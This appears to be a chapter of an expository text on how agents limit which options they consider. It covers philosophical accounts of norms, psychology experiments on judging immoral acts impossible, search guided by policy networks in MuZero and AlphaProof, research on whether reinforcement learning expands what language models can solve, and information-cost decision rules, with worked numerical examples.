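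### Norms and unthinkable actions

A plan excludes options only until the agent completes it or gives it up. Norms, promises and a person's character can exclude some actions for much longer, and philosophers have described several ways this happens.

Joseph Raz introduced the idea of an *exclusionary reason* in the 1970s. An ordinary reason counts for or against an action, whereas an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, a friend offers a woman an investment and needs an answer that night. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her own judgment, not because she has judged it a bad investment. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it is a reason not to act on her view of its merits.

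Raz thought that promises and rules work partly as exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard certain other reasons. Suppose the host has promised a guest that there will be no meat. The promise is a reason to cook something else, and also a reason to disregard today's low price for chicken. If it were only an ordinary reason, a large enough discount could outweigh it. An exclusionary reason has a limited scope, so the promise may exclude price without excluding a medical emergency, much as a filter override lets some options through.

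Exclusionary reasons differ from a filter because, as Raz held, they exclude acting on certain reasons but not thinking about them. A soldier who treats an order as settling what to do may still lie awake considering whether it is foolish, in which case the order saves no time or attention. An exclusionary reason becomes an evaluative prior only if the agent also stops considering what it excludes.

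Bernard Williams wrote that some people find certain actions unthinkable, meaning that they would not entertain the idea of doing them and regard even weighing them as a moral failing. He also discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man first checks whether morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many".

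Harry Frankfurt used "unthinkable" in a different sense, for actions a person cannot bring herself to take. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes she cannot do it. She has not changed her mind about the arguments. Her will stops her from acting, and unlike someone with a phobia, she does not wish it were otherwise. Her candidate set included the option and she judged it best, so the limit is on what she can do. Such a limit saves deliberation only for a person who knows about it in advance.

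Someone who rejects an action after weighing it may behave exactly like someone who never considers it. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives the example of a hungry office worker who sees a candy bar on an absent colleague's desk. One worker might leave it alone because the risk of being caught outweighs the pleasure, and another because taking it never occurs to them. If the colleague went on holiday for a fortnight, the lower risk would lead only the first worker to take it.

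### Judging immoral acts impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, looked for evidence that people exclude immoral actions before thinking about them. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether solutions were possible. The 144 solutions were of five kinds. Josh could hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), sneak onto public transport (immoral), sell his car in exchange for a lift (irrational) or teleport (physically impossible).

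Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds. The rest had to wait at least that long and could then take their time. Phillips told the Harvard Gazette that participants called about a quarter of the immoral actions impossible when they had time to reflect, and as many as half when they were hurried. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips gives a figure of almost 40% for hurried judgments of immoral and irrational actions together. The two figures for hurried judgments are compatible because, according to Phillips (2017), time pressure had a weaker effect on judgments of irrational actions. It made no real difference to judgments of ordinary actions.

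Phillips and Cushman then asked what the people in the stories "could", "might" or "ought to" do. According to Inside Science's *Humans Need Time to Realize They Can Do Bad Things* (2017), hurried participants tended to reject the same actions whichever question they were answering. A third study asked whether someone had been forced to act as they did, and the answers matched people's hurried judgments of what was possible more closely than their considered ones.

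The effect seems reliable. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated it in a study whose plan a journal had reviewed in advance. They also found that it depended on how immoral the action was, for instance whether it was killing a person or torturing a child. They had expected the norms of war, which permit killing enemy fighters but not civilians, to change what people judged possible, but the war setting did not have the effect they predicted. These quick judgments may therefore adapt poorly to unusual circumstances.

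Norms rule out options even more strongly for young children. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* cites studies in which children aged three to five judged stealing to be impossible and to require magic about as often as they judged this of breaking a physical law.

The same paper describes a larger experiment with 240 actions. In one story, Emily finds that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream, lie about the cake, or postpone the party for a month. The researchers recruited 584 people and asked each one of five moral questions, such as whether an action was acceptable or whether Emily should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they took their time. Hurried participants were also more likely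 to call improbable, irrational and impossible actions impermissible. People seem to start by sorting actions roughly into those worth considering and those not, and to distinguish the reasons for excluding them only when they have more time.

These experiments do not directly show that immoral options fail to come to mind. The researchers named every action, so participants had to think about each one at least briefly. Hurried participants may also have misread the question, since "you can't take that" often means only that you mustn't. The study of forced actions counts somewhat against this explanation, because nobody asked those participants what was possible.

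*How we know what not to think*, a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. So if actions that have usually led to guilt or punishment seldom come to mind, norms may work partly through cached values.

### Can it be rational to ignore an option's merits?

An agent that drops an option without evaluating it may be dropping the best one available. The host who declines the drink at seven might have enjoyed it far more than cooking. It seems irrational to prefer a worse plan just because one adopted it first.

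The usual reply is that agents have limited time and attention, so the fair comparison is between general policies for handling options. Suppose the host receives 20 invitations and suggestions during the evening. Each would take six minutes to consider, and one would save 15 minutes. Considering them all would take two hours and leave no time to make dinner. A host who ignores them all will miss the useful one but still do better overall.

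This works well for options the agent has not examined, but less well once the agent can see that an option is better. Suppose the host sees at once from a message that a friend has a spare curry ready to bring over. The host has already done the thinking, so the effort of thinking is no longer a reason to keep cooking, and a host who carried on anyway would be following a rule after the reason for it had gone.

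Bratman addressed this in later work on the stability of intentions. In what he calls the two-tier approach, we first work out which habits of reconsidering serve an agent best in the long run, then judge each decision by whether it fits those habits. For people, Bratman restricts the approach mainly to options they pass over without reflection. Once they do reflect, they should go by the reasons they now see. He conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit designing artificial planners with limited resources. That seems reasonable for a designer who must choose one setting for thousands of decisions, though the designer would still do well to let the agent act on improvements it notices without extra computation.

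People also rule options out for reasons other than limited time. Williams's unthinkable actions would presumably stay unthinkable for someone with plenty of time. Fiery Cushman suggested to the Harvard Gazette that treating wrong actions as impossible may protect people from temptation, because admitting that an action is possible might make it appealing. Raz's tired investor has a similar reason not to rely on her own assessment. In both cases, weighing the option could lead to the wrong answer, and extra time might make that more likely.

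An agent that excludes options because its weighing may be unreliable needs a different kind of override. An option's apparent merits are poor grounds for an exception, since a tempting option looks good by definition. But a filter with no exceptions would also block the rare justified case, such as sneaking onto a train to get medicine to someone who is dying. The override has to rely on signs that temptation cannot easily produce, such as a danger to someone else's life, and an agent with a strong enough motive may still persuade itself that it has seen one.

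## Trained models that propose actions

Plans and norms mainly exclude options, while a trained model can propose them because it has learned from many earlier problems which actions tend to be worth examining. AlphaGo and its successors, AlphaZero and MuZero, use a *policy network*, a neural network that takes in a position and assigns a prior probability to each possible move. Similar networks now propose robot movements and steps in mathematical proofs.

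### Search guided by a policy network

These programs use a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The original method judged a position by playing random moves from it, but AlphaZero and MuZero rely on a network's estimate of the position's value. The program builds its tree through repeated *simulations*, each of which has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves already in the tree, choosing one at each position, until a move leads to a position that is not in the tree yet.
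2. Add that position to the tree, and get the network's prior over its moves and its estimate of the position's value.
3. Pass the value back along the path, updating each move's average value and its count of visits.

After a few hundred simulations, the program plays a move, usually the one with the most visits.

The choice in the first step follows a rule called PUCT. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, give it for MuZero. The program picks the action with the highest

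Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value the search has found for action a so far, P is its prior probability, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The number c controls how much the prior matters. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and has barely grown after a few hundred visits. The second term is a bonus for actions the network favours. It shrinks as the search tries an action and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the prior matters most at the start.

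Suppose a program has two moves to choose from. The familiar one has a prior of 0.9, and every visit gives it a value of 0.5. The surprising one has a prior of only 0.1 but is worth 0.8. The program treats untried moves as worth 0. After four visits to the familiar move, the scores are

familiar: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √4 / 5 = 0.95
surprising: 0 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √4 / 1 = 0.25

so the fifth visit also goes to the familiar move. The surprising move has to wait until the 32nd visit:

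| Visits so far, all to the familiar move | Familiar move's score | Surprising move's score | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.250 | Familiar |
| 16 | 0.765 | 0.500 | Familiar |
| 31 | 0.6957 | 0.6960 | Surprising |

A single visit is then enough to show that the surprising move is better. Its score jumps to 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √32 / 2, or about 1.15, compared with 0.70 for the familiar move, and the search concentrates on the surprising move from then on.

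If the surprising move's prior were 0.01, the search would not try it until after about 1,800 visits. The delay grows roughly with the square of 1/P because the bonus depends on the square root of the number of visits. In Go, Hubert and colleagues ran 400 simulations per move in training and 800 in tests, so their program would never have tried such a move, even though PUCT only uses soft weighting.

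Designers can shorten the delay by giving untried moves a higher starting value or by adding random noise to the prior. With a starting value of 0.4 rather than 0, the move with a prior of 0.01 would get its first visit after about 220 others. If noise instead raised that prior to 0.05, the wait would fall from about 1,800 visits to about 100. MuZero adds noise only at the current position, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes, so the search can still miss a strong reply several moves ahead.

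The search also improves the prior. The program trains its network to predict how the search divided its visits, so a move that did better in the search than its prior predicted gets a higher prior next time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, compared the network's choices with and without a search. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the choices made with a search were better throughout training, so the network could keep learning from them. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man. But if the search never visits a good move, the network learns to give that move an even lower prior, which the noise is partly meant to prevent.

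### When there are too many actions to list

MuZero gives a prior to every possible action, which is practical in Go, where there are at most 362, but not for a simulated humanoid whose every action sets 21 numbers. Even with only seven settings for each number, there are 7²¹ (about 6 × 10¹⁷) possible actions. Hubert and colleagues therefore built Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions, K, at each new position and searches only those.

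Sampling creates a bias if the program draws actions from the prior and then also uses the prior in the PUCT rule. A likely action benefits twice, because it is more likely to be drawn and gets a larger bonus once it has been. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by replacing the prior with a quantity proportional to

(share of the draws ÷ probability of being drawn) × P(s, a)

When the program draws from the prior itself, the last two quantities cancel, and each action's weight is simply its share of the draws.

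Suppose move A has a prior of 0.5 and move B has a prior of 0.05, and the program draws ten times. Move B has about a 40% chance of being drawn at least once. If it is drawn once, its corrected weight is 0.1. Averaged over many sets of draws, the corrected weights are 0.5 and 0.05, the same as the priors. Without the correction, B would have a weight of 0.05 when it was drawn and 0 otherwise, for an average of about 0.02. The program would then favour A by 25 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

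A designer can also have the program draw candidates from a flatter version of the prior, so that unusual actions come up more often. The correction then lowers their weights again, so the search doesn't spend more time on them than the prior justifies unless they turn out well.

Hubert and colleagues prove that as K grows, the result approaches that of a search over all actions, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The error is larger when the program rarely draws the actions that a full search would favour.

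In practice, small samples were enough. Sampled MuZero played Go nearly as well with 50 of the 362 moves as a version that considered them all. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few, but three were nearly as good as the full set. The humanoid learned to run with only three samples per decision, and using more than ten didn't improve the results further. Hubert and colleagues ran each version only once in the two games, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

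The correction makes the weights right on average over many decisions, which is what training needs. It cannot help with a single decision if the best action was never sampled. A move with a prior of 0.01 has about a 60% chance of being absent from 50 draws, and if it is absent, the program has pruned it for that decision.

Some designers deliberately use a trained prior for hard pruning. In *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023), Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues trained a network on recordings of a person steering a robot through ready-made movements, such as grasping or sliding, with no particular task. The network learned how likely the person was to choose each movement in each situation. When the robot later learned a task by trial and error, it ignored every movement whose probability fell below a threshold. For example, it could grasp or slide when near a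 door, but could only move to another spot when in the middle of the room. The robot needed much less practice than with the comparison methods, one of which used the same recordings for soft weighting. The approach depends on the person having made every useful movement often enough to pass the threshold.

### Choosing candidates as a set

Drawing candidates from a good policy may not produce a good set of candidates. Suppose the dinner host can look into three dishes before choosing one. Lasagne, cannelloni and macaroni cheese each have an 80% chance of suiting the guests, but all three fail if someone cannot eat wheat. If they always succeed or fail together, looking into all three is no better than looking into one. If the host instead looks into lasagne, curry and an omelette, with independent chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, at least one will suit the guests 96% of the time, even though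 these dishes are worse on average.

Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling (2020), in *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces*, point out that programs like AlphaZero train their networks to imitate the search, which concentrates on high-value actions. This training in effect rewards the network for proposing actions with a high average value. But a planner that examines every proposed action will carry out only the best one, so only the highest value among them matters.

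Training a network directly on the highest value is difficult, because only the best candidate in each set then gives the network anything to learn from. Ahmad and colleagues instead put the candidates in order and credit each one with its *marginal utility*, the amount by which it improves on the best candidate before it:

U = Q(a₁) + Σ max(0, Q(aᵢ) − best of Q(a₁), …, Q(aᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs from the second candidate to the last. If four candidates have values of 3, 1, 5 and 4, then U = 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5, which is also the highest value in the set. But the network now learns from two candidates, the first and the third. A network could also increase a later candidate's credit by making earlier candidates worse. To prevent this, the training method treats the earlier values as fixed when it credits a later one.

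Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on the last shot of a round in simulated curling, a sport in which players slide stones towards a target on ice. The program chose the speed and angle of the shot, but the stone never went exactly as intended. A network trained on 640,000 positions proposed up to 32 shots, and a planner simulated their outcomes and picked one. On 3,072 new positions, the program scored over 0.15 points more per shot than a planner that used a trained policy, and it also beat programs that used hand-written curling knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues say a gain of that size can be worth more than a point over a ten-round game.

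Maps of the proposed shots suggest why. The policy's candidates were all in one region of possible speeds and angles, while the new network's covered several. If the best shot lay outside that one region, a planner restricted to the policy's candidates could not find it. A second planner, which could add shots close to those it had already tried, narrowed the gap but did not close it when run with few simulations.

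In curling, the network also did better than one trained directly on the highest value. In a game with a million possible actions, where the program placed three pieces on a grid, the two networks did equally well and both beat a trained policy. Judging the candidates as a set therefore helped in both games, but splitting the credit helped only in curling, where training was harder. Both games involved a single decision, so they do not test how well the method works when an agent must propose sets of actions at every step of a long plan.

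A designer can also build variety into the list of candidate actions. *Improved POMDP Tree Search Planning with Prioritized Action Branching* (Mern, Yildiz and colleagues, 2020) does this for a program that places sensors on a grid and has up to 20,000 actions to choose from. The program scores each action by adding its expected immediate reward to λ times the information it is expected to provide. It takes the best action for each of 20 values of λ, so its candidates range from the most rewarding to the most informative. Unlike a network that proposes actions directly, the program has to score every action to find these candidates.

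### A prior with and without search

In *PRISM*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained prior and search each contribute in four simulated control tasks, including PushT and a cube task like those used to test SAGE. As in the SAGE tests, the ordinary planner uses a world model to refine random action sequences. They added a small network that predicts a sequence of actions from the current situation and the goal, and estimates its uncertainty about each action.

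The planner combines this prediction with its usual random starting point and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. If the usual distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network predicts an action μ with standard deviation σ, the planner samples around

μ / (1 + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, sampling centres on 0.8 times the predicted action and covers a narrower range than usual. With σ = 3, it centres on 0.1 times the predicted action, and the planner searches almost as if it had no prior.

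The table gives the share of trials that succeeded. The planner had four times as many candidate sequences per round when it searched without the prior.

| Task | Prior alone | Search alone, 128 candidates | Both, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 28.2% | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| TwoRoom (going through a door) | 75.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 7.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |

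The combination did best in every task. The most surprising results were for Reacher, where the network learned from recordings in which the arm never reached its target. Its predictions almost always failed when the robot carried them out directly, but they still helped the planner, probably because an action can be roughly in the right direction without being accurate enough to succeed.

To test the effect of a bad prior, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the recorded actions with random ones and retrained the network. When half the recordings in PushT had random actions, the network's average uncertainty rose from 0.53 to 3.08. With 32 candidates, the planner still succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without a prior. A planner that started from the network's prediction without blending it with the usual distribution succeeded only 45% of the time, which was worse than using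 no prior.

Random actions in the training data do relatively little harm, because a network trained on them produces an uncertain prior. Recordings that were consistently wrong could produce a prior that confidently favors the wrong actions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior can harm planning. They also tested the method on two real robots. One succeeded in 14 of 40 trials with the prior and 10 without it, and the other succeeded in 18 with it and 12 without it. These are too few trials to establish how much the prior helps outside simulation.

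### Searching for proofs

Language models can propose actions that consist of text, where the number of possible actions is practically unlimited. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that uses such a model to search for mathematical proofs. AlphaProof works in Lean, a computer language in which software can check every step of a proof. A state consists of what remains to be proved and what the proof may assume. An action is a *tactic*, a line of text that tells Lean how to transform the state, for example by introducing a new quantity or simplifying an equation.

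AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The search uses the PUCT rule with three changes to suit proofs:

- At each new state, the network writes several tactics. Lean runs them, and the program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
- If the search keeps returning to a state, the network writes more tactics for it. The program asks for another batch whenever the number of batches so far is at most C × N^α, where N is the number of visits and C and α are constants. If C were 1 and α were 1/2, a state with 100 visits would have had about ten batches.
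- When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since one part it cannot prove makes the others useless.

The second change makes pruning temporary. A tactic missing from the first batch can still be added later if the state seems promising enough for the search to return to it. The network's prior therefore affects both which tactics are in the tree and which of them the search favours.

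The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written proofs. Most of its later training came from its own attempts. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it still gave AlphaProof a statement to work on. The network learned only from the attempts that succeeded.

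AlphaProof can also retrain its prior for a particular problem if the problem is very hard. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them before and while it attempts the original. The table gives its results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Computing time is the average per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

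| Method and computing time | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching for 360 times as long solved about ten percentage points more of the problems. Practice on variants added more, but it also used at least 100 times as much compute as the longest search. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better prior and how much a longer search would have achieved.

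At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, with two to three days of practice for each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This process resembles the generating and testing of candidates in Newell and Simon's account of problem solving.

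Later provers rely more on reasoning in ordinary language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between informal reasoning and pieces of Lean code, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which also combines the two. These models can narrow down their options by considering and rejecting ideas in words before they commit to a formal step. The survey also describes ProofNet++, which sends Lean's error messages back to the model so that it can correct its proof. Early versions of Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were still well behind AlphaProof on hard problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues report that they scored 1.6% and 5.3%, respectively, on the Putnam set.

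### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to find solutions that the *base model* (the model before this training) would not have proposed, or only makes solutions it could already propose more likely.

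Much of the evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is therefore the average success rate of a single attempt. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers usually draw n solutions, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

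where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 solutions are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Pass@1 and pass@k correspond to the two ways of judging candidates in the curling experiment. Pass@1 measures the average quality of the candidates, which ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise. Pass@k depends on the best candidate in a set, which matters more to a planner that can check many candidates.

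Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 821 new competition problems:

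| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They conclude that the trained model's abilities remain limited by those of its base model. They explain that a language model has too many possible texts to explore at random, so it depends on its prior to find any that earn a reward. This means training can reward only texts that the prior already leads the model to propose.

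A base model given hundreds of tries might reach correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the tests. Pass@k can also detect a real expansion in the problems a model can solve. When a small model learned from solutions written by a stronger model, it beat its base model at every k they tested.

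The evidence that training makes a model lose solutions is weaker than the evidence that it adds few. Yue and colleagues tried six training methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On the 821 problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 and three scored slightly below. On an easier set, all six scored slightly above it. The clear decline came with longer training.

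*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Across both problems, its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

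An overall score can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Chance could account for some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average will succeed at least once in about half of all batches of 256, so the problem can seem to become solvable or unsolvable when the model hasn't changed. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment that trained only on problems on which none of eight attempts had succeeded. This raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

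*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on the losses and distinguishes preserving rare solutions from making reliable ones more likely and from discovering new ones. It tested a training method that protected problems the base model solved only occasionally. This method did better than ordinary training, mostly because it lost fewer of those problems. The experiments covered one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

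Other replies changed how long or when the model trains. ProRL, a 2025 project, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually surpass its base model, although their own longer runs moved in the opposite direction. A successful long run would refute the claim that a base model always sets the limit. But if it also used different problems or a different training method, it would not show that the extra training time was the cause.

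*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already seen. Reinforcement learning on a set of questions mainly raised pass@1 if the model had already been trained on correct solutions to them, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 if it had not. This may be because a model already trained on the solutions had little left to discover. However, in Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models sometimes overtook trained ones only after more than 32 attempts, so a gain at pass@32 may not hold at pass@256.

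*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations rather than their success rates. It concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents errors in arithmetic. This supports the view that training mostly reweights the prior, though the evidence covers only one narrow skill.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adding a new solution. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. Failing 256 times shows only that a solution is probably rare. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Training that raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten would add nothing in the strict sense, but it would let an agent with limited computation, such as one using Levin tree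 search, find that solution for the first time.

By that practical standard, the 2026 results count against the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, but Yue and colleagues' main observation still holds for the kind of training they studied. AlphaProof suggests one way past the limit. Its search combines tactics from many separate proposals and drops those that fail, so it can find a proof that the network would almost never write in a single attempt. The network then learns from that proof. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

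## Rules for combining a prior with a goal

The PUCT rule determines which move a tree search examines next. A more general rule gives the probability that an agent with limited time to think will choose each action, based on its prior and how much it values the results.

### Paying to depart from the prior

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive the rule from the idea that it takes an agent effort to depart from what it was already inclined to do. They assume that the effort of settling on an option depends only on the option's prior probability, that less probable options take more effort, and that when the agent narrows down the options in stages, the effort of each stage adds up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so settling on an option with prior probability p takes −(1/β) log p units of effort, where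 β is a positive number. If halving the possibilities takes one unit, settling on an option with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A larger β means that the same choice takes less effort, so β measures the agent's resources.

Suppose the agent's prior gives each action a the probability p₀(a), and after some thought the agent chooses it with probability p(a). Ortega and Braun's agent picks the probabilities p that maximise

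∑ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) ∑ p(a) log [p(a)/p₀(a)]

where U(a) is the utility of action a. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from the prior, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(b) e^(βU(b)) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

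To see why, call this solution p*. Its definition implies that U(a) equals (1/β) times log [p*(a)/p₀(a)] + log Z. Substituting this into the quantity the agent maximises gives

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) ∑ p(a) log [p(a)/p*(a)]

The agent cannot affect the first term. The second is a penalty for any difference between p and p*, so the agent does best when p equals p*.

Suppose the dinner host usually makes lasagne, but one of tonight's guests cannot eat wheat. The table shows how often the host would choose each dish with little, moderate and ample time to think.

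| Dish | Prior | Utility | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 70% | 0 | 65.2% | 19.7% | 0.0004% |
| Curry | 25% | 2 | 28.5% | 52.0% | 3.3% |
| Risotto | 5% | 3 | 6.3% | 28.3% | 96.7% |

With little time, the host mostly follows the prior, and with ample time almost always picks the best dish. In between, the most likely choice is curry, which is neither the usual dish nor the best one. At β = 1, always serving risotto would give a utility of 3 but incur a penalty of log 20, or about 3.0, for departing from the prior, so the net utility would be almost zero. Following the prior incurs no penalty and gives an average utility of 0.65. The rule's mixture gives 1.89 with a penalty of 0.62, for a net utility of 1.27. A dish with a prior of zero would stay at zero however large β was, so the rule cannot restore options that hard pruning has removed.

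Ortega and Braun argue that the agent never calculates this trade-off, which would be harder than just finding the best dish. Instead, it draws options at random until its time runs out and keeps the best one. The formula only describes the resulting choices. If the host drew five dishes from the prior, the best would be lasagne 17% of the time, curry 61% and risotto 23%, which is fairly close to the column for β = 1. The host would need about 67 draws for risotto to be as likely as it is at β = 5. Ortega and Braun prove that the sampled choices and the formula's converge as β and the number of draws increase, but that is partly because both end up picking the best option every time.

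### Treating success as evidence

The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If e^(βU(a)) is the chance that action a succeeds, p(a) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it succeeded. (Utilities above zero would give chances above one, but subtracting a large enough constant from every utility fixes this without changing p(a).) *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) extends this idea to sequences of actions. The agent plans by assuming that it succeeded and inferring which actions it took.

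This can make the agent reckless when results are uncertain. Suppose β is 1 and the agent can either take a sure utility of 1 or make a bet with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of −5. The bet is worth −3.5 on average. But an agent that assumes success also assumes it was lucky, and scores the bet at

log (0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^−5) ≈ 7.7

so it prefers the bet. Levine's remedy is to let the agent adjust only the probabilities of its own actions and keep those of the outside world fixed. The agent then scores the bet by its average and usually declines it.

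### Telling habits from preferences

An observer who sees how often the host serves each dish at β = 1 cannot work out what the host values. Any agent with prior p₀ and utility U behaves exactly like an agent with a uniform prior and the utility

U′(a) = U(a) + (1/β) log p₀(a)

because e^(βU′(a)) equals p₀(a) e^(βU(a)). In the example, U′ is −0.36 for lasagne, 0.61 for curry and 0.00 for risotto. The choices therefore fit a host who likes risotto best but tends to think of lasagne, and they fit equally well a host who has no such habit and likes curry best.

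This equivalence is convenient for a designer who only wants to compute a policy. Levine assumes a uniform prior, and notes that this loses no generality because the designer can move any other prior into the reward. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that researchers can also use the model to recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If they assume a uniform prior here, they will mistake habits for preferences.

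Watching the host with different amounts of time to think can separate the two. For any two actions a and b, the rule implies that

log [p(a)/p(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + β [U(a) − U(b)]

The left-hand side is a straight line when plotted against β. Its slope is the difference in utility, and its height at β = 0 depends only on the prior. For risotto and lasagne, the left-hand side is −2.34 at β = 0.1 and 0.36 at β = 1. The slope is therefore 3, the true difference in utility, and the height at β = 0 is −2.64, the logarithm of 5%/70%. The two explanations also make different predictions. At β = 0.1, a host with no habits and utility U′ would serve lasagne only 32% of the time, compared with 65% for the host in the table.

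The method assumes that the prior and the utilities stay fixed while β changes. That may be false, since a host in a hurry might value quick dishes more. The observer also has to know how the values of β compare, because otherwise they can't locate β = 0 on the line. Watching several decisions that share a prior but have different utilities can help, because their lines meet at β = 0. Similarly, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites studies that reduced ambiguity about an agent's reward by combining its behaviour across several tasks. Even then, doubling every β and halving every utility would leave the choices unchanged, so the scale is a matter of convention.

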